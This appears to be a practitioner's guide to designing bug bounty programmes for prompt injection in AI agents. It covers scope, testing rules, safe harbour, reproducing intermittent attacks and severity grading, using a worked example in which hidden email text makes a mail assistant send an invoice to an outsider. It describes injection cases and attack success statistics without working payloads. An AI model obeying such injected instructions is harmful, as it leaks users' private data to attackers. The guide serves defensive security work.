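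TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google takes content complaints, including jailbreaks and alignment issues, through its feedback button instead of the bounty. For everything else, a single panel considers both the abuse and security reward tables and pays the higher amount, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Researchers therefore don't lose money by choosing the wrong category within the bounty.

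People who find a prompt injection can lose a lot by reporting it through the feedback button. Someone who mistakes an injection for a content problem may send a report of data theft to a channel meant for complaints about wording. The mistake is easy to make because SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* also reported that prompt injections were out of scope.

A smaller company should offer one form and sort the reports itself. Each report needs one case number and one named person responsible for it until another team accepts it. The company also needs a way to find injections among the feedback. For the mail assistant, the harness could flag any complaint about a session in which the assistant read an outside email and then used a tool.

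A report can reach the right team and still be dismissed. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, warns that AI teams may close reports as "expected probabilistic behavior" and that researchers will stop submitting after a few such replies. The post recommends giving the AI team the same deadlines as the security team. These deadlines should apply to a mitigation, such as a filter or a reduced permission, because retraining a model takes much longer.

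### When several companies supply the product

HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for programme owners, advises them to start by listing every AI component they plan to test, including file upload processors and any services the AI can reach. The mail assistant's list might contain a model from an AI developer, the owner's harness, and a mail service and file store that two other companies run. The owner should note which company is responsible for each component.

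A researcher usually can't tell which component failed, so the application owner should accept every report about its product. The company that can remove the flaw by changing its own component should do so. Until then, the application owner has to protect its users, if necessary by switching off a tool.

In practice, the owner can divide the work like this:

- The tool's supplier should fix the flaw if the tool gives out data, or performs an action, that the user's credentials don't allow.
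- The model developer should receive a copy if the same technique hijacks the model in unrelated products.
- The application owner should fix everything else, including cases where every component works as intended but the combination is dangerous.

The application owner is mainly responsible for fixing the flaw that allowed the invoice theft. The mail service only delivered a message, and the file store only returned a file that the user had allowed the assistant to read. The model followed a stranger's instruction, but its developer can only make that less likely. The application owner let the assistant send attachments to new addresses without asking the user, and can change that quickly. The owner should add a confirmation step and send the test case to the model developer.

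The assistant's owner should not send the researcher to the model's developer instead. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, covers OpenAI's own products, so it might not accept an attack on an assistant that another company built on an OpenAI model. If the file store had returned another customer's invoice, however, the storage company would have to repair its access check, and the owner should disconnect file search until the check was repaired.

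Some companies hold users partly responsible for prompt injection. GitHub generally doesn't treat "prompt injection via content the user chose to feed to an AI tool" as a security flaw. It argues that the user decided to trust the content, just as someone who downloads a project and runs its code has decided to trust that code.

The argument works better for running code than for reading it. People often ask an AI tool to examine an unfamiliar project because they don't yet know whether to trust it, and asking for a summary doesn't authorise the project's author to direct the tool. GitHub says it wants to hear about attacks that bypass a real control without requiring users to "actively trust malicious content". The mail assistant's flaw would probably still be reportable under that rule, because the user never chose the stranger's email.

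Passing a report to a supplier can also expose the researcher to legal action, because they may have broken the supplier's terms during the test. Anthropic's policy lets it share report details with third parties as needed. GitHub promises to share technical details only after it has notified the researcher and the third party has agreed not to take legal action, and to share the researcher's name only with written permission. GitHub's terms protect researchers better, so an application owner should copy them.

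The owner should also avoid penalising a researcher because the fault was a third party's. Anthropic may pay a researcher $100 when it coordinates a repair that a third party makes, which is very little for a serious flaw in a shared component. A reward based on the harm to the application's users would be better, whoever makes the repair.

### Rules for testing

In an ordinary web attack, the researcher chooses the target, but a prompt injection may affect any agent that reads it, including agents whose owners don't know about the test. The programme therefore needs stricter rules about where researchers place their injections.

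**Accounts.** Researchers should own both the attacking account and the victim account. Anthropic requires them to register with a HackerOne email address and to put their HackerOne name in their requests, which helps its staff investigate. A programme can also provide test accounts, as HackerOne recommends.

The victim account should contain only planted data. HackerOne suggests a separate test environment filled with dummy data that the owner can reset. For the mail assistant, the data could be a folder of invented invoices, each with a unique code. The code helps the owner recognise a stolen file, but it doesn't prove an attack because the researcher could open the file and copy it, so the harness log should show that the assistant sent the file after reading the hostile email.

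**Entry points and destinations.** The tianpan.co post recommends stating whether researchers may email the agent's inbox, upload hostile documents or register a website for the agent to visit. The rules should also list which tools researchers may try to misuse and where the output may go. For the mail assistant, researchers could send injections to their own victim account and have the assistant send files only to an address they control.

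Researchers should not put injections on public pages that strangers' agents may read. The comment attack on YouTube's Ask Studio is fairly safe to test on a researcher's own channel, but the same text under a popular video could affect a creator who never agreed to the test. If a test needs a web page, the researcher can put it at an unlisted address, show the injection only to the test agent and delete the page afterwards. Anthropic's ban on compromising other people's accounts implies much of this, but the programme should state it outright because researchers may not see a comment on a web page as an attack on anyone's account.

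**Third parties' terms.** OpenAI requires tests involving MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools) to comply with any third party's terms. This protects the companies that run the tools, but it could prevent some of the most useful tests if those companies forbid security research. The application owner can ask the supplier for permission or build a dummy version of the service. A dummy file store would be enough to reproduce the invoice theft because the missing confirmation step is in the harness.

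The last rule should tell researchers when to stop. Anthropic forbids them to keep any data they collect or to exploit a flaw further than is needed to prove it, and it requires them to report accidental access. Tests on agents need a more specific rule because an agent may keep acting after the researcher has seen the first real record. The researcher should end the session, disconnect the agent from the account and report what it reached without opening the data to check. They should also delete any hostile emails or saved memories, which could otherwise restart the attack.

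### Safe harbour

A safe harbour has to cover the testing that the programme invites. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, found that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. A promise not to sue doesn't help much if the company can still close the researcher's account.

In 2022, HackerOne introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard text for research on conventional software. On 20 January 2026, it added a version for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts this version agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The company also grants a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service and agrees to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work.

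The AI version covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around safety measures, which may not count as traditional security research. A test of the mail assistant involves both kinds of research, because the hidden text tests the model and the file search tests the software around it, so the owner should adopt both texts. New programmes on HackerOne receive the Gold Standard by default, but owners must select the AI version themselves.

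Neither text changes the programme's scope. The AI version also applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so the mail assistant's owner can't authorise attacks on the mail service. Hidden text sent to the assistant will also reach the outside developer's model, so the owner should check that its contract with the developer allows such testing before inviting anyone to take part.

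A company's promise of legal protection does not bind prosecutors. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's framework as an attempt to get companies to offer similar protection for AI research, including work on safety and unintended behaviour.

The wording matters most when the company and the researcher disagree. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and should not withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its rules, but keeps the final decision for itself. HackerOne's position is better for injection testing because a researcher doesn't fully control a hijacked agent, and an accident may look deliberate in the logs.

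HackerOne also suggests that clear authorisation "may" help distinguish research from a data breach that a company must report under privacy law. It says it is not giving legal advice, so an owner should get a lawyer's opinion before relying on this.

### Public, private and live programmes

A public programme attracts the widest range of people and ideas but also the most unusable reports, and a private programme limits both. OpenAI's biology bounty in 2025 invited a vetted list of testers and took applications from others, who had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan. OpenAI (2025) put every prompt, response and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. Most injection research doesn't need that much secrecy, because test material such as an invented invoice is harmless. Starting privately is still useful for an owner who can't predict how many reports will arrive. HackerOne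 publishes a leaderboard of researchers with experience of AI models, which can help the owner decide whom to invite.

Live events bring researchers together for a short, intensive search. Google's first AI event, in Tokyo, produced 70 valid reports and $400,000 in rewards, according to heise online's *Google*. Google also recorded 77 reports at a Las Vegas event and 107 at one in Mexico City, which covered Android and cloud products as well as AI.

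An event suits prompt injection because researchers can explain an unreliable attack while engineers watch it. But it tests only that week's version of the product, and a later model update or new tool may allow other attacks. HackerOne advises owners to freeze non-critical updates during the testing period and announce any emergency patch, so that researchers know what they are testing.

New features need their own rules. OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for newly launched features, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports. Anthropic, by contrast, treats products in beta or research preview as non-core for their first month. OpenAI's approach seems better for agents, since a new tool can expose users' files on its first day. The mail assistant's owner could run a private campaign before each major release and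 keep a public programme open for the rest of the year.

### GitHub's two tiers and AI-written reports

GitHub split its bounty programme on 27 July 2026 because its queue of reports kept growing. It kept a public programme but made its invite-only tier permanent, with higher payments, faster responses and closer contact with its engineers. GitHub (2026) now pays fixed amounts in the public programme:

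| Severity | Public programme | Invite-only tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News calculated in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that GitHub's public payments fell by at least half at every level. A researcher can qualify for the VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub also introduced a minimum HackerOne Signal score, which reflects how a researcher's past reports fared. Newcomers and others below the minimum may submit up to four reports while they build a record.

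In an earlier post, GitHub had already described a sharp increase in reports that had no working proof of concept, described attacks that turned out not to work, or concerned issues it had publicly ruled out. GitHub welcomes AI tools but expects a person to reproduce the result before submitting it. Long AI-written reports slow triage even when the finding is real, because the triager has to find it among the filler.

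The headline of Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, presents AI as the main cause of the growth in reports. GitHub's own account is broader. It says more new people are taking part and established researchers are working faster, and it gives no figure for the share of reports that AI wrote. Some of the growth across the industry is useful work. HackerOne figures for 2025, cited in the tianpan.co post, show that validated AI vulnerability reports rose 210%.

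On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty until at least the first quarter of 2027. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google's statement that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. The pause doesn't affect reports about the software supply chain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*, and Google encouraged researchers to use its other programmes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had closed their bounty in January after receiving seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours.

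False reports could take even more time to handle in an injection programme, because one failed test isn't enough to dismiss them. The mail assistant's owner can save time by asking reporters for the test session number. If the harness log shows no file search and no outgoing message, the triager can return the report without rerunning the attack.

A submission limit also helps, and GitHub's four-report allowance gives newcomers a reasonable chance. GitHub's payment gap is harder to defend, because a newcomer receives $10,000 for a critical flaw that would earn an established researcher at least $30,000, although the danger to users is the same. An owner that copies the two tiers should at least review urgent reports equally fast in both.

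### A model scope statement

HackerOne's guide offers a sample rule that an AI assistant should not access other users' data or change the current user's account. That rule wouldn't clearly cover the invoice theft, in which the assistant opens the current user's own file and sends it to a stranger. The statement below therefore defines the boundary by who receives the data and who approved the action. It also lists what the company won't pay for, which the tianpan.co post describes as the most useful part of a scope document.

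> This programme covers the current public release of the mail assistant, including how it reads mail, searches files and sends messages. Do not attack the mail service, file store or model separately. If you can't tell which component caused a flaw in the assistant, report it to us and we will contact the supplier. We accept attacks in which one person's text makes the assistant disclose another person's data, change it or act on their behalf without their approval, even if the assistant had permission to use every tool involved. We do not pay for jailbreaks that affect only your own session, changes to the assistant's wording alone, or leaked system prompts that contain no secrets, but you can report these with the feedback button. Use only the test accounts and sample files we give you, send injections only to your own victim account, and direct any output to an address you control. Do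 not put injections on public pages or in documents that other people use. Follow the terms of any outside service, and ask us for a dummy version if they prevent a test. If the assistant reaches real data, end the session, disconnect the assistant and tell us what happened. Do not open, copy or keep the data. Send your report through our security form with the session number, the steps, and the number of attempts and successes. You may use AI tools, but you must reproduce the attack yourself. We authorise good-faith research under these rules, will not take legal action over it, and waive any of our terms of service that would prevent it. We will not give your name to a supplier without your written permission.

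## Reproducing an attack that works only some of the time

In the first year of its AI rewards, Google learned that even a well-written report with a screen recording may not be enough to reproduce a flaw. When Google staff try an attack and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack "just happens about once every hundred times". A triager would have to run a one-in-a-hundred attack about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

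### Why a working attack fails in triage

The first reason is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is, and each choice affects later ones, so a small early difference can decide whether the assistant sends a file. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), a study of jailbreaks, found that setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation for some models. Changing the setting may also produce a version of the product that no customer uses.

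The model may also have changed since the researcher's test. Google says that closely related models can respond differently in subtle ways, and that a flaw can disappear and reappear as the tuning changes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took attacks that had each worked at least once in a contest for attacking AI agents and reran them on 15 models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A valid report submitted just before such an update could easily look false a day later.

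Other failures come from differences in the setup. The company's internal test build may have a different system prompt from the public product. The researcher's attack may depend on an earlier conversation, such as one about invoices between the user and the assistant. Account settings also determine which tools the assistant can use and what it remembers. A triager who tests the mail assistant on a new, empty account will see the attack fail because there is no invoice to find.

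A triager can avoid many of these problems by copying the researcher's setup. In the contest, each scenario began with a prewritten conversation that had one marked place for the attacker's text, so every attack on that scenario ran in the same context. A triager can replay a saved conversation in the same way.

Each run should also start from a clean copy of the test environment. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes testing each injection on coding agents 50 times, each time in a new container (an isolated software environment) so that nothing carried over. If runs shared a mailbox, the first successful theft would leave the attacker's address in the mail assistant's sent folder, and the assistant might then treat it as a known contact.

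Runs can also be too similar. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which a hundred runs amounted to "one attempt replicated", because the prompt, the temperature and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices) never changed. The triager can detect this problem by counting the distinct responses. If all 20 are identical, they probably amount to one result.

### What OpenAI's 50% rule leaves open

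OpenAI says a third-party injection "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". This gives researchers a target, but its announcement doesn't specify the number of trials, the model version or what counts as success.

Press accounts of the programme's rules refer instead to consistent reproducibility. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for "consistently reproducible" issues of high severity, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* gives the same reproducibility requirement as a general condition. Few people would call an attack consistent if it fails half the time. OpenAI may regard 50% as consistent enough for an injection, but a researcher whose attack works 55% of the time can't be sure it qualifies.

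**The number of trials.** If the rule sets no number, a researcher can keep testing and stop as soon as half the runs have succeeded. Suppose the true success rate is $p$, below one half. The first run succeeds with probability $p$, which already gives one success out of one. If it fails, the successes eventually catch up with the failures with probability $p/(1-p)$. The total chance of reaching 50% at some point is therefore

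$$p + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p$$

An attack that works 40% of the time would reach the threshold in 80% of such searches. The researcher need not be dishonest, since people naturally stop testing when the results look good. A programme can prevent this by fixing the number of trials in advance and counting all of them. The experiments in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) followed such a rule, with ten repetitions of each condition and no reruns of unfavourable ones.

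OpenAI may update the product while a report is awaiting review, so the fairest rule is to test the model version that the researcher used. If that version is no longer available, the company should rely on its own log of the researcher's session.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* counted a run as successful only if the agent completed the whole malicious objective. For one task, the agent had to commit code containing a backdoor and push it to an internal repository. By that standard, an attack on the mail assistant succeeds only if the assistant sends a message with the invoice attached. A run in which it finds the invoice and drafts a message but doesn't send it would not count.

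The triager also needs to run the test without the attack for comparison. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's task, counts an attack as successful only if the same effect does not occur in a run without it. For the mail assistant, the triager would send the same email without the hidden text. The assistant might still send the file if the visible text asks for an invoice and the user has told the assistant to answer such requests.

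The same benchmark doesn't count an agent test as an attempt if the agent never reads the place that contains the injection. This makes sense for measuring whether the model obeys, because it can't obey an instruction in an email it hasn't opened. But the triager should separately record how often the assistant opens such an email in normal use, since this affects how many real victims an attacker could reach.

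Researchers can also inflate a success rate by leaving out early failures. Participants in the agent contest could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues rightly used all attempts to calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an injection achieves its stated effect. A bounty researcher may develop an attack over dozens of runs and report only the last few, so the programme should ask for new trials with the final text.

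### What twenty trials can show

Suppose the triager runs the invoice theft 20 times and it succeeds 12 times. The observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, or a Bayesian alternative. With $N$ trials, an observed rate of $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

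$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{4N\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

If an attack succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 39% to 78%. The triager therefore can't be confident that the attack works at least half the time.

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a margin around the observed rate, gives a similar answer here. It is misleading when every trial fails, because its width shrinks to zero and the result looks certain. The Wilson interval for no successes in 20 trials runs from 0% to about 16%, so 20 failures don't rule out an attack that works one time in ten. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, in tests on yes-or-no data with 15 trials, Wilson intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time, compared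 with 72% for a standard textbook method.

Now suppose the programme accepts an attack only if it succeeds at least 10 times in 20. If the runs are independent and the true rate is $p$, the chance of acceptance is

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

Suppose a programme wants to accept attacks that work at least half the time, so it runs each one 20 times and requires 10 successes. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will still pass about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 13% of the time. Requiring 50 successes in 100 trials reduces these errors to about 3% and 2%, but few triage teams can run and check every report 100 times.

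Published experiments vary by similar amounts. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* measured how often a poisoned agent still completed its legitimate tasks, and got 36% in one batch and 52% in another. The researchers treated the batches as consistent because their Wilson intervals (24–50% and 38–65%) overlapped, although overlap doesn't prove that the underlying rates were equal. In a bounty test with a 50% threshold, one batch would have passed and the other failed. The real uncertainty may be larger than the intervals suggest, because each repetition included several tasks whose results may have been related.

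### One set of trials, several success rates

Researchers also disagree about how to summarise repeated trials. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, reports the ordinary attack success rate but also estimates the chance that all of $k$ trials succeed. If $c$ of $n$ trials succeeded, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*On Task, Off Track* instead reports both the success rate of a single attempt and the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts worked. The mail assistant's 12 successes in 20 trials give very different figures on these measures:

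| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | $12/20$ | 60% |
| Three out of three succeed | $\binom{12}{3}/\binom{20}{3}$ | 19% |
| At least one of three succeeds | $1-\binom{8}{3}/\binom{20}{3}$ | 95% |

The last figure is the most relevant to security, because a thief needs the invoice only once. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a similar measure, which counts a case as a success if any of several separate attempts works, including attempts that rewrite the attack as a real attacker would between emails. A programme that demands "consistent" success is asking for something closer to the middle row, which measures how dependable the attack is.

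*The Great Pretender* reports that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to succeed more than once. This is not clear evidence for a stricter test, because the decline during evaluation came from the judge, a second language model that decided whether each response was harmful. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, they found no decline, even when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

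Their result is a good reason to use ordinary software instead of a language model for the decision wherever possible. For the invoice theft, a short program can check the outgoing mail for the unique code in the planted invoice. The agent contest checked for harmful actions with software in this way, and used a language model mainly to judge whether the agent's final answer concealed them.

### Whether to set a threshold

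Requiring a minimum success rate saves triage time. If an attack must work half the time, a triager can reject one that works far less often after a few runs, and a researcher can check the requirement before submitting. Engineers can also confirm a fix more easily when the attack works often.

A threshold also filters out chance results, but this matters less for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot may write something offensive without any attack, but a mail assistant is very unlikely to send an invoice by chance to an address that appears only in an email's hidden text. One logged success and a clean comparison run are therefore good evidence that the injection works, and further trials mainly measure how often it does.

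The case against a threshold is that attackers can try again cheaply. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 5% attack sent in 50 emails, this is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The same attack would almost never pass a 10-in-20 rule:

| True success rate | Passes the 10-in-20 rule | At least one success in 50 emails | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one success |
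|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost never | 39% | 299 |
| 5% | Almost never | 92% | 59 |
| 20% | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 40% | 24% | Over 99.9% | 6 |
| 60% | 87% | Over 99.9% | 4 |

The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this formula for jailbreaks when each attempt involves a new request, but shows that risk grows differently when an attacker keeps trying the same one. Similarly, suppose the attack on the mail assistant works 10% of the time on half of all accounts and never on the rest, perhaps because of a setting. Sending one email to each of 50 random users would still succeed at least once about 92% of the time, but sending all 50 to one random user would succeed only about half the time.

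In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, though some kept failing. The model they tested dates from October 2024, and newer ones may resist better.

A measured success rate applies to only one wording of an attack. When CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for one particular model, the best succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. A researcher whose attack works 30% of the time may have found a flaw that a more patient attacker could exploit far more reliably.

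An attack with a low success rate can also succeed many times across many users. Dziemian and colleagues found attack success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models, but note that deployed agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Their attackers could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action to trigger, so real attackers might succeed less often. Even so, an attacker who emailed 1,000 users of the mail assistant with an attack that works 5% of the time could expect about 50 invoices.

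On balance, recording an attack's success rate and passing it to severity grading is better than rejecting every report below 50%. The grader should treat the rate as one researcher's result, since a determined attacker may do better. A programme with a long queue could still use the 50% threshold to decide which reports to handle first.

This approach needs a limit on testing, or one doubtful report could take up a week. The mail assistant's triager could run 20 trials by default, and 60 if the attack would expose private data. If all 60 fail, the attack is unlikely to have a 5% success rate, but it could still have a 1% success rate. If every trial fails but the company's log confirms the researcher's original result, the report should still go forward. If the log doesn't confirm it, the triager should invite more evidence and mark the report "not reproduced" rather than "invalid", because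 the failed trials don't prove that the attack never works.

### The evidence a report should contain

A good report allows a triager to repeat the test and to check the original result even if the repeat fails. For the mail assistant, it should include:

| Evidence | What the researcher should provide |
|---|---|
| Exact input | The original email file, including hidden text and formatting, and the user's request to the assistant |
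| Model and product version | The app version and model name, if the product displays them |
| Setup | Connected tools, permission settings, saved memories and any earlier conversation |
| Time | The date, time and time zone of each run |
| Trial count | The number of runs with the final text, chosen in advance |
| Failures | Every unsuccessful run, with the point at which it stopped |
| Tool log | The file searches and outgoing messages, or the session numbers that let the company find them |
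| Observed effect | The message received at the researcher's own outside address, with the planted invoice attached |
| Comparison run | The result of the same test without the hidden text |

The original file matters because a screenshot can't show hidden text, and copying the visible words into a new email may remove the attack. Besides counting towards the success rate, failed attempts can show engineers which step needs a firm control, for example when the assistant always finds the invoice but sometimes refuses to send it.

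Researchers often can't see the exact model version or the full tool log, so the company should not reject a report for lacking them. Google said it would explore ways to gather the technical details needed for reproduction while protecting users' privacy. The mail assistant's owner can do this fairly easily in a bounty programme by displaying a session number and keeping full logs for the test accounts, which contain only invented data.

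If the triager still can't reproduce a serious attack, they can ask the researcher to demonstrate it on a call, which takes little effort compared with another 300 runs.

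## Severity levels based on harm and user interaction

After a triager confirms that an attack works, the company has to decide how serious it is. The severity level usually determines how quickly engineers must act and how much the researcher earns. Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd (another bounty platform) have published severity scales that cover AI systems. The invoice theft ranks at the top of one scale and two levels lower on another.

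### Microsoft's table

Microsoft's severity table for AI systems has three rows for prompt injection:

- **Critical:** the attacker steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on another user's behalf, without the victim having to do anything.
- **Important:** the attacker achieves the same thing, but the victim has to take some action, such as clicking once or more.
- **No severity:** the attacker only influences the model's output. Microsoft assesses this separately as a content-related issue.

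The first two rows describe the same harm, so their severity level depends only on whether the victim has to act. The invoice theft is Critical because the victim doesn't have to click anything.

The rows don't account for how many people an attack affects or how long the effect lasts. No row covers an instruction saved to memory or an attack that spreads between users. Microsoft also doesn't define "privileged actions", so it isn't clear whether sending an ordinary email in someone's name would count.

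The prompt injection rows also don't account for how sensitive the stolen data is. Read literally, they rate a zero-click injection that leaks trivial data as severely as one that copies a whole mailbox. Microsoft does consider sensitivity elsewhere in the same document. If an attacker gets a model to reveal what another user typed, the flaw is Important when the text was confidential and Low when it wasn't. A zero-click injection that steals a confidential prompt could therefore be Critical under one heading and Important under another. Microsoft's staff have some room to resolve such conflicts, because the company calls the tables "guidelines" and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

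The three rows were the same in June 2026 as in November 2024, but other parts of the document have changed. Microsoft has removed one of the original table's three categories of AI flaw, poisoning, which means tampering with a model or its training data. Microsoft now assigns no severity to content-related issues and only decides whether they are in scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the model's response is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Its list of content topics includes weapons and election misinformation. A biased summary of one supplier's email doesn't obviously fit any of the topics, although Microsoft says the list is incomplete.

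### HackerOne and Bugcrowd

HackerOne's guide for programme owners suggests four severity levels, with examples of each. An attack is Critical if it uses the assistant to change another user's password, or if it tampers with the documents the assistant searches for answers so that every user sees misleading content. An injection that changes another user's settings is High. Disclosing sensitive information about another user is Medium, or High if the disclosure is broad. Disclosures that concern only the current user are Low.

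These examples are graded by effect and, less consistently, by the number of people affected. None of them depends on what the victim has to do. HackerOne's scale is stricter than Microsoft's in some cases and more lenient in others. It would probably rate the theft of a single invoice as Medium, two levels below Microsoft's rating. But it rates misleading content as Critical if it reaches every user, while Microsoft's table gives no severity to an injection that only influences output.

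Bugcrowd grades flaws mainly by type, giving each type a priority from P1, the most urgent, to P5. According to Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy*, its engineers started from industry guidelines and then considered the outcomes of past reports across its programmes, including how often companies accepted or excluded each type. The priorities therefore partly reflect what customers have been willing to accept, which is a questionable guide for a flaw as new as prompt injection.

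Version 1.17 of the taxonomy, reproduced in Docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*, lists only system prompt leakage under "Prompt Injection" and rates it P2. Microsoft doesn't consider such leakage a vulnerability. A separate entry in the taxonomy covers injections that use up an application's resources, but it has no fixed priority.

A triager using this taxonomy has to classify the invoice theft by its effect. The closest entry is leakage of personal information across tenants (customers' separate parts of a shared service), which is P1. Misinformation is P4, and running code inside a sandbox is P2. The rating explicitly depends on the number of victims only for denial of service, which is P2 if it affects the whole application and P4 if it affects one tenant. No entry mentions clicks or saved memories.

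Version 1.17 dates from August 2025. Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026) records version 1.18 on 9 March 2026 and mentions only a feature that suggests ratings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on its properties. The AI priorities have therefore probably stayed the same. Bugcrowd accepts that context can change a rating, so a triager can depart from the listed priority.

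### Why was a one-click flaw Critical?

Microsoft doesn't always seem to follow its own table. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files if the victim clicked one link. Under the table, that would be Important, but Microsoft rated it Critical in its official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

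Press reports disagree about who called the flaw "critical". Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the word to Varonis and says Microsoft scored the flaw as medium. Varonis did call it critical in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), but Microsoft's advisory also called it critical and separately gave it a medium CVSS rating. That rating also records that the victim had to act, so Microsoft knew about the click when it published the advisory.

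Besides SearchLeak, Microsoft gave a Critical rating to a Copilot flaw from March that required user interaction and was difficult to exploit, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026). Sources disagree on whether a third Copilot flaw requires user interaction. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists it as Critical with no interaction, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists interaction as required. Microsoft may not rate every Copilot data leak as Critical, because Action1's *CVE-2026-26133* labels another one Important.

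Microsoft's advisory doesn't explain the SearchLeak rating, and several explanations are possible.

Microsoft may have decided that having to click a link didn't justify a lower rating because the flaw was easy to exploit. The malicious link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it and a careful person might still have clicked. Ease of exploitation can't be the whole explanation if the March flaw followed the same policy, because that flaw was hard to exploit and still received a Critical rating.

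The advisory classifies SearchLeak as command injection, which appears in Microsoft's severity table for online services. That table links severity to the sensitivity of the data and puts customer data in the most sensitive class, so theft of a customer's emails could be Critical with or without a click. But the table's example of a Critical injection gains privileges in another tenant. For cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in the victim's browser, its Critical example requires no action by the victim. Microsoft evidently still considers clicks when it uses this table.

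Microsoft's staff may rate data theft from Copilot as Critical by default because Copilot can reach so much of a company's data. They may also have applied the AI table unevenly. Action1's example would be evidence against a strict default if that flaw was comparable, but four flaws are too few to infer a policy from.

The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher with a one-click attack can cite SearchLeak to argue for Critical, and the company can cite the table to argue for Important. A programme can avoid this dispute by publishing its own rule about clicks and explaining any exception to the researcher.

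### A four-level scale

The scale below is new. It combines these sources, and no programme has tested it. It lowers the level when the victim has to act, as Microsoft does, and gives weight to the number of people affected, as HackerOne does. It adds persistence, which none of the published scales treats systematically. The starting level depends on the most harmful effect the researcher has demonstrated and on whether the victim could undo it.

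| Starting level | Most harmful demonstrated effect |
|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider obtains private data such as files, messages or passwords, or the agent does serious damage that the victim can't undo, such as paying money or permanently deleting files |
| High | The agent does something limited that is hard to take back, such as sending a message in the victim's name |
| Medium | An outsider learns something minor, such as when the victim opened an email, or the agent changes a routine account setting |
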